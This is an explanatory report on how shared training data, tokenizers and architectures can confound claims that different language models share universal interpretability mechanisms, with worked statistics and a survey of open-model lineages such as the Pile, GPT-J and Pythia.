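# Shared training data and tokenizers as confounds in claims that language models share mechanisms

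## What it means to call a mechanism universal, and why agreement can mislead

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network that turn an input into an output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes much of it as reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. They hope to find a mechanism, the internal computation by which a model produces a given behaviour, and they usually find it in one model. When it also appears in other models, they often call it universal and take the agreement as a sign that the mechanism belongs to language modelling in general. This inference is less secure than it looks, because many language models learned from the same text, cut into the same units, in networks of closely related design, and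 any of these common factors could have produced the agreement.

### What goes into a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of units called tokens and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its developers pretrain it on a body of text called a corpus. For *Convergent Evolution*, a study of how models represent numbers, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on ten billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 gives each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, so 417 is one token, while a six-digit number takes more than one.

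A network's architecture is its design, including how many layers it has and how information moves through them. Most current language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An LSTM, an older design, has no attention heads and passes a running summary from each token to the next. The seed is the random number that fixes the network's initial weights and often the order of its training data. Pythia, a suite of open English-language models, includes nine seeds at each of four sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Models of the same size share an architecture and training text but start from different weights.

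Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, writes a model instance as m<sub>A,θ,D</sub>, where A is the architecture, θ the set of initial parameters and D the dataset. A claim about "language models" is then a claim about a whole population of such triples, of which any study has examined only a few. The notation leaves out the tokenizer. Trott allows for further axes, and the tokenizer should be one, since two developers can tokenize the same corpus differently.

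### Features, circuits and the induction circuit

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations, the numbers that a layer computes for a given input. In an example from Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, a model that reads the token "dog" may represent "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Single neurons rarely correspond to single features. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, report a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers now often separate such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features in a large dictionary. A good SAE on that layer would give cat faces and car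 fronts separate entries.

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a mechanism. The best-known example in language models is the induction circuit, which uses two attention heads to continue repeated sequences. After "A B … A", the model predicts B. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the tokenizer has split the name into "D", "urs" and "ley".

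1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The activations at "urs" now carry the information that "D" came before.
2. An induction head, in a later layer, works at the final "D". It searches the earlier text for a position whose preceding token was also "D", arrives at "urs", and raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

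This works even if the model never saw the name Dursley in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore identify induction heads by giving a model the same sequence of random tokens twice, so that memorised phrases cannot help. They also note that the circuit cannot form in a one-layer transformer, because the second head needs the output of the first.

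### The claim of 2020

Olah and colleagues stated universality as the last of three openly speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence came from image models. Four models with different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network) all had neurons that detect curves and neurons that respond to fine texture on one side of a patch and coarse texture on the other. They saw a couple of such low-level features both in models trained on the usual ImageNet and in models trained on Places365, a set of scene photographs. They called this evidence anecdotal and asked for more than correlated neurons, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies will fire on many of the same pictures even though they are different features. A proper demonstration would identify the same features in several models and then find the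 same pattern of weights connecting them.

If the claim held in its strongest sense, they wrote, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look them up in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Rai and colleagues argue that universality matters for language models too, because many findings come from toy networks and universality would justify applying them to large ones.

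Later work has made the claim narrower and more exact. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) define it as the claim that models learn similar features and circuits "when trained on similar tasks", and they distinguish two strengths. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in every model trained in a similar way. Under weak universality, the same principles govern all the models, but each network implements them somewhat arbitrarily. They tested this on small networks that learned to combine the elements of finite groups, for example to work out the result of reshuffling five objects twice. The networks all used the same general algorithm, which represents the elements as matrices and multiplies them, but the choice of matrices varied with the seed. They count this as good evidence for the weak form and against the strong one, and conclude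 that interpreting one network is not enough.

Calling circuits in two models "the same" also requires a criterion, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott lists five respects in which two circuits might correspond: what they do, where in the network they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other components, and what region of weight or activation space they occupy. He thinks induction heads correspond well in the first four. Researchers who report a universal circuit have often checked only what it does.

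If all current models share a mechanism because they were trained on a common body of web text, the next model trained on that text will presumably have it too, so findings about the mechanism will transfer. But the mechanism may disappear when developers change the text or the tokenizer, and a researcher who took it for a fact about language modelling will have no warning of this.

### Where agreement can come from

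If two models both contain an induction circuit, the explanation that makes universality interesting is that the task forces models to develop one. Text in any language repeats names and phrases, and Trott notes that keeping track of earlier token sequences is an intuitive way to predict the next token. Huh and colleagues proposed a broader version of this idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which the world itself causes separately trained models to approach a shared statistical model of reality.

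The agreement may instead come from a peculiarity of the shared corpus. Web text is full of repeated menus and boilerplate, so a model trained on it gets more practice at copying than one trained on edited books. Shared mistakes are useful for detecting such effects because, unlike shared correct answers, they can't be explained by the answer being true. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), a preprint on what language models state about the world's writing systems, found that four models made correlated errors and attributed this to properties of their shared training text. However, it examined only outputs, and the errors may be correlated for other reasons.

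Models that share a tokenizer have to solve the same subproblems. Because the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into three tokens, a model has to complete the name from its first token, a task suited to an induction circuit. A tokenizer that kept the name whole would remove this task. Arithmetic is a clearer example. Fu and colleagues explain that when a tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, each step of an addition becomes a sum modulo 1000.

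Architecture can favour a solution or rule it out, as the one-layer transformer shows. It may even make models look alike before they have learned anything. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models by centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score between 0 and 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Pairs of trained models averaged 0.612, while pairs with random weights averaged 0.864. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity others have reported comes from architecture.

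That conclusion is a little hasty, because the measuring method can also create similarity. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, applied several measures to the same 44 image and language models, after rotating each model's activations to line up with another's. One measure tests whether the gap between two models' activations on one input points the same way as their gap on another input. It was between 0.87 and 0.96 in every condition, even for untrained networks, because it is high whenever the two models' average activations differ. A second measure tests whether the step from one input to another, such as from cat to dog, has the same direction in both models. It was near zero for untrained networks and 0.91 for the concepts of trained language models. A high score therefore means little without the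 same score for untrained networks. SAEs need similar care, because researchers train them too, and two SAE dictionaries may match partly because they were trained the same way.

The remaining possibility is that one model was copied from another. Developers often start a new model from the weights of an old one and train it further (fine-tuning), or train it to reproduce another model's outputs (distillation). An induction circuit in the new model then doesn't count as an independent case. The similarities that copying leaves depend on the copying method and on how similarity is measured. Shang and colleagues found that fine-tuning kept the representations of individual inputs similar while the directions between inputs diverged. Distillation that preserves the relations among inputs had the opposite effect.

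These explanations can all be true at once, and a causal graph helps to keep them apart. An arrow runs from the world to the corpus, since people write about what exists. Arrows run from the corpus to each model trained on it and usually to the tokenizer as well, because developers fit tokenizers to samples of text. The tokenizer, architecture, prediction task and seed each have an arrow to the model's mechanism. Where one model copies another, an arrow runs directly between them. Both mechanisms and the measuring method have arrows to the similarity score. Anything upstream of both models can make them agree, but comparisons often vary only one of these causes, the seed.

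Two features of the graph cause most of the difficulty. First, a text-only model learns about the world only through its corpus, so agreement between two models with the same corpus cannot show whether they agree because of how things are or because of how that text describes them. Second, a developer chooses a model's corpus, tokenizer and architecture, often by reusing an earlier model's choices, so the three vary together and the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of another. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found, in four models, that architectural family predicted alignment better than training organisation or data source did, and added that architecture is correlated with training data. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) compared 43 models and found that family and generation mattered more than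 specific architectural differences. The two results seem to conflict, but "family" in released models combines design, data and tokenizer, and neither comparison separates their effects.

### The corpus as environment or as ancestor

Biologists have long faced a version of this problem. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), which takes some of its test questions from biology, describes when they call a repeated trait convergent. The trait must appear in species so far apart on the family tree that common ancestry cannot explain it. The usual example is the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as the octopus.

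Fu and colleagues apply the term "convergent evolution" to language models. They report that very different systems form similar periodic representations of numbers, and they attribute this to "shared constraints from training data and tokenization". In this analogy, the corpus is the environment. That is defensible, because each training run starts from random weights and the text then shapes the network from outside, as a habitat shapes a lineage.

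But a shared corpus can equally be treated as common ancestry. Developers copy a corpus from project to project, accidents included, so a formatting quirk can reach every model trained on it whether or not it is useful, much as related species can carry the same harmless mutation. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* leans toward this view, though without the biological terms, when it treats "shared training-data statistics" as the alternative to a deeper convergence.

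Whether a trait shared by two models counts as convergent or inherited depends on how the models are classified. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a taxonomy in which the transformer and Mamba, a newer design without attention, are genera, and GPT, Llama and Mistral are species. Suppose a transformer and a Mamba model, trained on the same corpus with the same tokenizer, represent numbers in the same periodic way. Under this taxonomy they are distant relatives, so the trait is convergent. If models were classified by their training text instead, the two would be siblings and the same trait would be inherited.

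Both usages are reasonable. Fu and colleagues want to know why such different designs end up with similar features, so it is natural for them to treat the text as background. The question about universality is whether a model nobody has examined yet, perhaps trained on other text with another tokenizer, would also form the mechanism, so the corpus is one of the things that has to vary. This report therefore uses *convergence* to mean agreement that would remain if corpus, tokenizer and architecture were changed independently, and *inheritance* to mean agreement that comes from something shared or passed on, whether corpus, tokenizer, design, weights or outputs. Induction heads do not form in one-layer transformers, and perhaps no mechanism survives every change, so a claim of convergence has to specify the corpora, tokenizers and architectures it covers.

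## How much a second model adds when it shares data with the first

A claim of convergence covers many models that nobody has examined, so it depends on how well the examined models represent the rest. If four models have the same induction circuit but all learned from the same text, they may provide little more evidence of convergence than one model would. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much more.

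### What a handful of models represents

Trott describes a model by its architecture, initial parameters and dataset to ask which other models a finding applies to. A researcher who maps a circuit in OpenAI's GPT-2 only to describe that model has no sampling problem. But most interpretability researchers hope to make general claims, so they treat GPT-2 as a sample from some population. Trott compares this with cognitive science, where researchers have long drawn too many of their participants from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries. Psychologists at least know whom they have left out, whereas nobody has yet worked out what a representative sample of language models would contain.

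Trott thinks two circuits can correspond in five respects, and each leads to a different kind of general claim. A researcher might claim that every model has heads with a certain function, or that these heads always sit about halfway up the network. In Trott's view, circuits probably have to correspond only in function to count as the same, and the other respects are extra information. A sample can support one claim but not another, so a researcher has to say what the models agree about before counting how many agree. Across seeds of Pythia, for example, Trott found that heads attending to the preceding token emerge at consistent times but in less consistent layers.

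### A worked example

Suppose a researcher finds a mechanism in one model and considers two hypotheses. The universal hypothesis is that every competent language model forms the mechanism. The corpus hypothesis is that only 30% of corpora lead to it, and that models trained on the same corpus either all form it or all don't. The 30% is invented, but the exact figure isn't important.

The likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should shift the odds between the universal hypothesis and the corpus hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the universal hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the corpus hypothesis is true. The initial finding has a probability of 1 under the universal hypothesis and 0.3 under the corpus hypothesis, so the ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If the researcher began with even odds, she should now be about 77% confident that the mechanism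 is universal.

She then finds the mechanism in three more models. If they were trained on the same corpus as the original model, the result was certain under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her confidence stays at 77%, no matter how many such models she tests. If they were trained on three independently chosen corpora, the result had a probability of only 0.3³, or 0.027, under the corpus hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is then (1/0.3)³, about 37, and her confidence rises above 99%.

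Finding the mechanism in more models trained on the same corpus is good evidence that the original finding was not an accident of initialisation, but it doesn't show whether the finding was an accident of the text. If the rival hypothesis were that the mechanism forms from only 30% of seeds, and three more seeds on the same corpus all produced it, the likelihood ratio against that hypothesis would be 37.

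Many pairs of corpora partly overlap. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a second model's corpus affects this mechanism exactly as the first one did, and that otherwise its effect is independent of the first. Under the corpus hypothesis, the probability of a second positive result is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. The ratio for one further model is about 1.4, compared with 3.3 for a model trained on an independent corpus.

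### Effective sample size

Statisticians describe the same loss of information as a smaller effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. Suppose that a researcher measures the strength of a mechanism in n models, that the measurements all have variance σ², and that every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

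For independent models it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Four models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 4/2.8, or about 1.4 independent models. Adding more of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. Spreading the models over several corpora helps much more. If models from the same corpus have a correlation of 0.6 and models from different corpora have none, twelve models are worth the following:

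| How the twelve models divide among corpora | Effective number |
|---|---|
| All from one corpus | 1.6 |
| Three from each of four corpora | 5.5 |
| One from each of twelve corpora | 12 |

If models correlate only because they share a corpus, r is the fraction of the total variation among models that lies between corpora. When seeds trained on one corpus give almost identical results, variation within the corpus is close to zero, so r is close to 1 unless results also barely differ between corpora. We therefore learn less about other corpora from another seed when the seeds are more consistent.

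Researchers cannot estimate r from models that all share a corpus, because those models provide no information about how much the result would change with a different corpus. They also cannot get r from a similarity score such as CKA, because CKA compares two networks, while r describes how a measured quantity varies across a population of models.

### The same problem in other sciences

In the late 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor reported that certain customs of marriage and descent went together across several hundred societies. Francis Galton asked how many of these societies were independent cases, since neighbours borrow customs and related peoples inherit them. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem, and they often respond by sampling one society from each cluster of related ones. Joseph Felsenstein raised the same problem for species in 1985. His method uses the evolutionary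 tree to compare the differences that arose between sister lineages after they split, because those changes happened separately despite the species' shared history. Climate science offers perhaps the closest parallel, because modelling centres reuse whole components of each other's code. Climate scientists trace how their models are related and sometimes give near-duplicates less weight in an average.

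These remedies all require some record of what each language model took from earlier projects. Trott hopes for a typology, or "phylogeny", of models that would predict which pairs share which mechanisms. Because a developer can take a corpus from one project, a tokenizer from another and an architecture from a third, it would probably need several family trees, one for each thing developers reuse.

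### Why equal predictions produce similar representations

The worked example assumed that models trained on the same corpus agree. There is a mathematical reason to expect this agreement in the last layer of a language model, at least in an ideal case.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if its predictions determine its parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two neurons together with their connections changes the weights and leaves the predictions as they were. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that a weaker property holds for the representations of many networks, including GPT-2. Their theorem covers models of the form

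p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token. The network turns x into f(x), a list of M numbers in its final layer, and holds another list of M numbers, g(y), for each token. The product f(x)·g(y) is the token's score, or logit. The proof is short.

1. Take two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), that make identical predictions. For any two tokens a and b, both models give the same ratio p(a | x) / p(b | x).
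2. The sum in the denominator cancels out of this ratio. Taking logarithms leaves (g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).
3. Do this for M pairs of tokens, and place the difference vectors side by side as the columns of two square matrices, L and L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. The matrix A is the same for every text x.

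So the two representations are equal up to an invertible linear map, which can rotate and stretch the space but not bend it. Step 4 needs M pairs of tokens whose difference vectors point in independent directions. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition, and it requires at least M + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so it easily meets that minimum.

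The proof doesn't depend on how the network computes f. Roeder and colleagues note that it could be an LSTM or a transformer. If two networks with very different architectures learned the same distribution over the same tokens, their final layers would match up to a linear map. In the ideal case, then, shared data and a shared vocabulary are enough to predict this agreement. A researcher who finds it across architectures has learned little about whether it would hold if the corpus changed. The vocabulary matters because y ranges over tokens, so the theorem doesn't apply to two models with different token sets, even if they were trained on the same text.

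Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, removed the diversity condition and asked which linear properties such models must share. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" runs parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". They proved that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same predictions have a property of this kind or none do. Under those conditions, a researcher who has found the property in one model learns nothing new by finding it in another with identical predictions, so the likelihood ratio is again 1.

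Some evidence indicates that real models behave roughly as the theorem suggests. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and compared each pair of sizes at the final layer and at three earlier layers. The final layers were much closer to linear maps of one another than the earlier layers were. In separate experiments with image models, linear similarity rose with the amount of training data and with network size.

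### When predictions are only nearly equal

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, so it matters whether the result holds approximately when their predictions are close. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that it may not. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities become more different. KL divergence is a natural choice because training a model to predict text amounts to reducing its KL divergence from the distribution of that text.

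Their counterexample relies on confident predictions. When a model is almost certain of the right label, the other labels have probabilities near zero, and rearranging those probabilities adds little to the divergence. The representation can therefore place its clusters of inputs in a different order, which no linear map can undo, while the predictions hardly change. In a simulated pair of such models, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors g(y) grew longer, while linear similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed at about 0.001.

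Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations more than once. Truck images lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a linear similarity of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is not small, so this pair shows only that equally good models can differ. A language model also has many more dimensions in which to arrange its clusters.

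A stricter measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compared the logits themselves, so that differences among very unlikely tokens count as well. If d is the root-mean-square distance between two models' logits, their linear similarity is at least

1 − d² / (Mμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. The models need the same number of labels and dimensions, but not the same architecture.

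A small KL divergence can ensure a small logit distance if every token has at least some probability τ, but the squared distance may still be as large as the KL divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is more than 20 million. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee gives no meaningful control in practice. They also trained small image classifiers (students) to imitate larger ones (teachers). On CIFAR-100, students that matched the teacher's probabilities reached a linear similarity of 0.52 with it and an accuracy of 48%, while students that matched its logits reached 0.76 and 49%.

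This weakens the argument from the theorem but doesn't overturn it. If training were perfect, we would expect models with the same data and vocabulary to have similar final layers. Real training brings models close only in the sense that guarantees little about their final layers. When two real models match closely, something else must also contribute, perhaps their similar design or a training method that favors certain solutions. Both groups found that larger networks resemble each other more, which fits this explanation.

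### Earlier layers and circuits

Most mechanisms that interest researchers operate before the final layer. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), which contains another identifiability theorem for next-token prediction, notes that linear representations of concepts often emerge in the middle layers and sometimes fade or change before the output. Its theorem, like most others, covers only the last layer.

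In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to earlier layers. They assume that a network's outputs are identifiable and that the part of the network between some earlier layer and the output stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two trained networks then have the same representation at that earlier layer up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). If the later layers distort distances strongly, the error can be too large for the result to mean much, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that L is difficult to measure in real networks.

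They also distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if repeated training always produces the same one, and structurally identifiable if the one produced corresponds to the hidden factors that generated the data. Structural identifiability requires extra assumptions about how the data arose. Consistency across training runs is therefore weak evidence that models have found how the world is organised, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis requires.

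Different computations can produce the same representations, so even a complete theory of representations wouldn't establish which circuits a model uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks that learned Boolean functions (rules such as "true if exactly one input is true") and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted a single circuit. More than one algorithm also passed their causal tests in the same network. If this is also true of large language models, two models can make the same predictions with different circuits. Finding the same circuit in two models that share a corpus would then be more informative than finding similar final layers. But a researcher who looks for a known circuit in a new model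 may then find it even though several other circuits would have fitted equally well.

### From word counts to circles

The identifiability theorems explain why two models with the same predictions should resemble each other, but not which shapes their representations will take. Other researchers had found that language models place the months of the year on a circle and historical years along a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived both shapes from counts of which words occur near each other in text.

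They begin with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word a single vector and learn only from pairs of nearby words. Earlier work had shown that the vectors approximately follow the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entry for words i and j is about

log(P<sub>ij</sub> / (P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>)),

where P<sub>ij</sub> is how often the two words occur together and P<sub>i</sub> and P<sub>j</sub> are how often each occurs at all. The entry is positive when the words appear together more often than chance would produce.

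Suppose that the matrix entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March have the same value as June and August. Each row is then the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sines and cosines of position in the calendar, and the strongest pair here completes one cycle a year. Plotting the months by these two coordinates places month t at (cos 2πt/12, sin 2πt/12), so the months lie on a circle. Years don't wrap around, so a similar derivation gives an open curve for them, with higher frequencies adding ripples.

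Karkada and colleagues trained word embeddings on English Wikipedia and found the predicted shapes both in them and in the internal representations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. Their proof covers only the word embeddings, so for Gemma they have a close match to the prediction but no derivation.

When Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, the months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. Other words supply the missing information: "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" more often near "August". Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, while adding number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

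They conclude that architecture-agnostic principles largely govern such geometry. That seems right about architecture, but their explanation makes the corpus the direct cause of the geometry. Whether the circle is convergent then depends on how many corpora have the symmetry, and most probably do if their writers live through seasons and write about them. Other features of the same representations look more specific to a corpus or tokenizer. The curve of years in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, which a great many Wikipedia articles cover. In Gemma 2, which splits numbers into single digits, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar representations. The strongest pattern among US states in Gemma 2 separates two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. That pattern has nothing to do with geography, but two models with this tokenizer could easily share it.

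Using Karkada and colleagues' approach, a researcher could also replace the invented 30% in the worked example with a measurement. They could count word pairs in a range of corpora and predict, before training anything, which corpora will produce the circle. This requires knowing the statistical cause of a representation, which nobody has worked out for most circuits.

### Which models the claim is about

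Someone might object that shared data is not a confound, because every useful language model is trained on web text. On this view, web text is one of the conditions under which language models exist, just as gravity is for the bodies an anatomist studies.

This is correct for some claims, such as a prediction that the next large web-trained model will contain an induction circuit. The formal arguments support this. If every corpus in the population produces the mechanism, the 30% in the worked example becomes 100% and both hypotheses predict the same thing, so there is nothing left to test. More generally, restricting the population to similar corpora reduces the variation between them, which lowers r and raises the effective sample size. The same four models can therefore have an effective sample size of nearly four for a claim about web-trained models, but little more than one for a claim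 about language models in general.

But web corpora differ, because developers choose different languages and dates, filter pages differently and add different amounts of code. Four models trained on one such corpus are still a single cluster within the narrower population, so the objection supports comparing several web corpora rather than testing the same one repeatedly.

It is also unclear how wide the population should be. Trott observes that available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because particular research and commercial interests determine which ones get built. But "possible models" is too broad if it includes networks trained on random strings, since no interesting mechanism would be universal among those networks. Chughtai and colleagues restrict universality to models trained "on similar tasks", which doesn't settle whether predicting Finnish statutes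 and predicting English web pages are similar enough. There is probably no single correct answer, so researchers have to state which population each claim covers.

The objection fails completely for claims about causes. Researchers often say that models form a circuit because predicting text requires it. Restricting the population to web-trained models cannot support that explanation, since they all learned from web text, which might itself be the cause. Similarly, an anatomist who has only seen people living under normal gravity can describe human bones accurately and still be wrong about why they are as dense as they are. Astronauts lose bone in orbit, which the anatomist could not have discovered by studying more people on the ground.

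## What the most studied open models have in common

Researchers can't tell how many models count as independent cases without knowing where each model's training text, tokenizer and design came from. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, often document these sources, and the same few recur.

### The Pile

Many of the models that interpretability researchers study learned from the Pile, a collection of 825 GiB of text, about 97% of it English. EleutherAI, an open research collective, assembled it from 22 components, which Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, describe one by one. Eight of them supply more than four-fifths of the text:

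| Component | Content | Share of the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | web pages from Common Crawl | 18.1% |
| PubMed Central | biomedical articles | 14.4% |
| Books3 | fiction and non-fiction books | 12.1% |
| OpenWebText2 | web pages linked from Reddit | 10.0% |
| ArXiv | research preprints | 9.0% |
| GitHub | computer code | 7.6% |
| FreeLaw | US court opinions | 6.1% |
| Stack Exchange | questions and answers | 5.1% |

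The rest includes patents, film subtitles, European Parliament proceedings and emails from the energy company Enron. English Wikipedia makes up only 1.5%, even though every article appears three times.

OpenAI built WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, by following links that Reddit users had upvoted. EleutherAI repeated the procedure for OpenWebText2, one of the Pile's two web components, using Reddit posts up to April 2020 and dropping links with a total score below 3. To build the other, Pile-CC, it trained a classifier to recognise pages that resemble OpenWebText2 and used it to select pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls. Reddit users' votes therefore influenced the selection of more than a quarter of the Pile and all of WebText.

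Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, list other models that used the Pile, among them GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and Meta's OPT. They also list Jurassic-1, a commercial model whose developers had discussed the Pile at length without stating that they trained on it. Biderman and colleagues discovered that it was trained on the Pile by extracting memorised text from the model, and the developers then confirmed this privately. Models can evidently share training data without their developers disclosing it publicly.

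EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B improved far more than GPT-3 models of similar size when its prompt contained five solved examples. So did GPT-J, a smaller model by Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki. The larger model's developers, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), suggest in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that the two models' shared training data may be the reason. That is plausible, but their nearly identical architectures would explain the similarity equally well.

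### Designs that pass from model to model

GPT-J departed from OpenAI's GPT models in two ways that later developers copied. One concerns word order. OpenAI's models learn a separate vector for each position in the text, while GPT-J uses rotary positions, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2021. An attention head at position m decides how much to attend to position n by multiplying a query vector from m with a key vector from n. With rotary positions, the network first turns the query through an angle mθ and the key through nθ. In two dimensions the product is then

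|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ),

where φ is the angle between the two vectors before the turn. The positions enter only through the distance m − n. A real head has many such pairs of dimensions, each with its own θ, and GPT-J rotates only the first quarter of them.

A previous-token head, which performs the first step of the induction circuit, has to attend to the token immediately before the current one. Rotary position embeddings may make such a head easier to learn. If they do, finding it in two models that both use them does not provide two independent pieces of evidence that language models in general develop it.

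GPT-J also changed the order of work within a layer. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads (Attn) and a feed-forward network (FF), which processes each position separately. If we leave out the normalisation steps, the usual arrangement is

y = x + Attn(x), and then output = y + FF(y),

while GPT-J runs the two parts in parallel:

output = x + Attn(x) + FF(x).

Parallel blocks made training about 15% faster in Wang's code. They also prevent the feed-forward network from using the output of the attention heads in the same layer. In every model with this design, a mechanism that needs attention first and the feed-forward network second must therefore span at least two layers.

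GPT-NeoX-20B adopted both changes, including the quarter of dimensions. It differs from GPT-J only in applying two separate normalisation steps instead of one, an oversight that Black and colleagues noticed too late to restart the training. Small experiments later found that this did not affect performance. Any project reusing the code could inherit this difference.

Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia with the same software library and kept rotary positions and parallel blocks. The usual advice was against parallel blocks in models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, but they used them at every size because developers of the largest models were adopting them and they wanted the suite to be consistent. A 70-million-parameter Pythia model thus has a feature that other developers chose for models a hundred times larger. They also trained each model on about 300 billion tokens to match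 GPT-3 and OPT, and they list an OPT model of equivalent shape for five of their eight original sizes.

Meta's Llama began another lineage, which later open families such as Mistral and Qwen largely followed. It also uses rotary positions, but its layers run attention and the feed-forward network in sequence, and its feed-forward network has a different form. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give both forms. In GPT-J and Pythia it is

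FF(x) = σ(xW<sub>up</sub>)W<sub>down</sub>,

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and each W is a matrix of learned weights. In Llama 3.1 it is

FF(x) = (σ(xW<sub>gate</sub>) ∘ xW<sub>in</sub>)W<sub>out</sub>,

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so that one set of values can switch another on or off. Kantamneni and Tegmark did their detailed analysis on GPT-J because its simpler form makes neurons easier to interpret. Convenience of this kind probably keeps researchers returning to the older lineage.

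### Vocabularies

GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size (50,257 tokens for GPT-2). GPT-J uses the same tokenizer.

For GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues trained a new tokenizer on the Pile with byte-pair encoding, the same procedure used for GPT-2's, and added tokens for runs of spaces, which are common in code. The new tokenizer still shares 73.5% of its tokens with GPT-2's. This overlap arose without any copying, because the procedure finds many of the same fragments in any large sample of English. Two tokenizers can therefore be similar even if their developers worked separately. Pythia adopted the GPT-NeoX-20B tokenizer, as did the first OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) point out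 in *Towards Universality* that the 130-million-parameter Mamba model shares both its tokenizer and its training corpus with Pythia.

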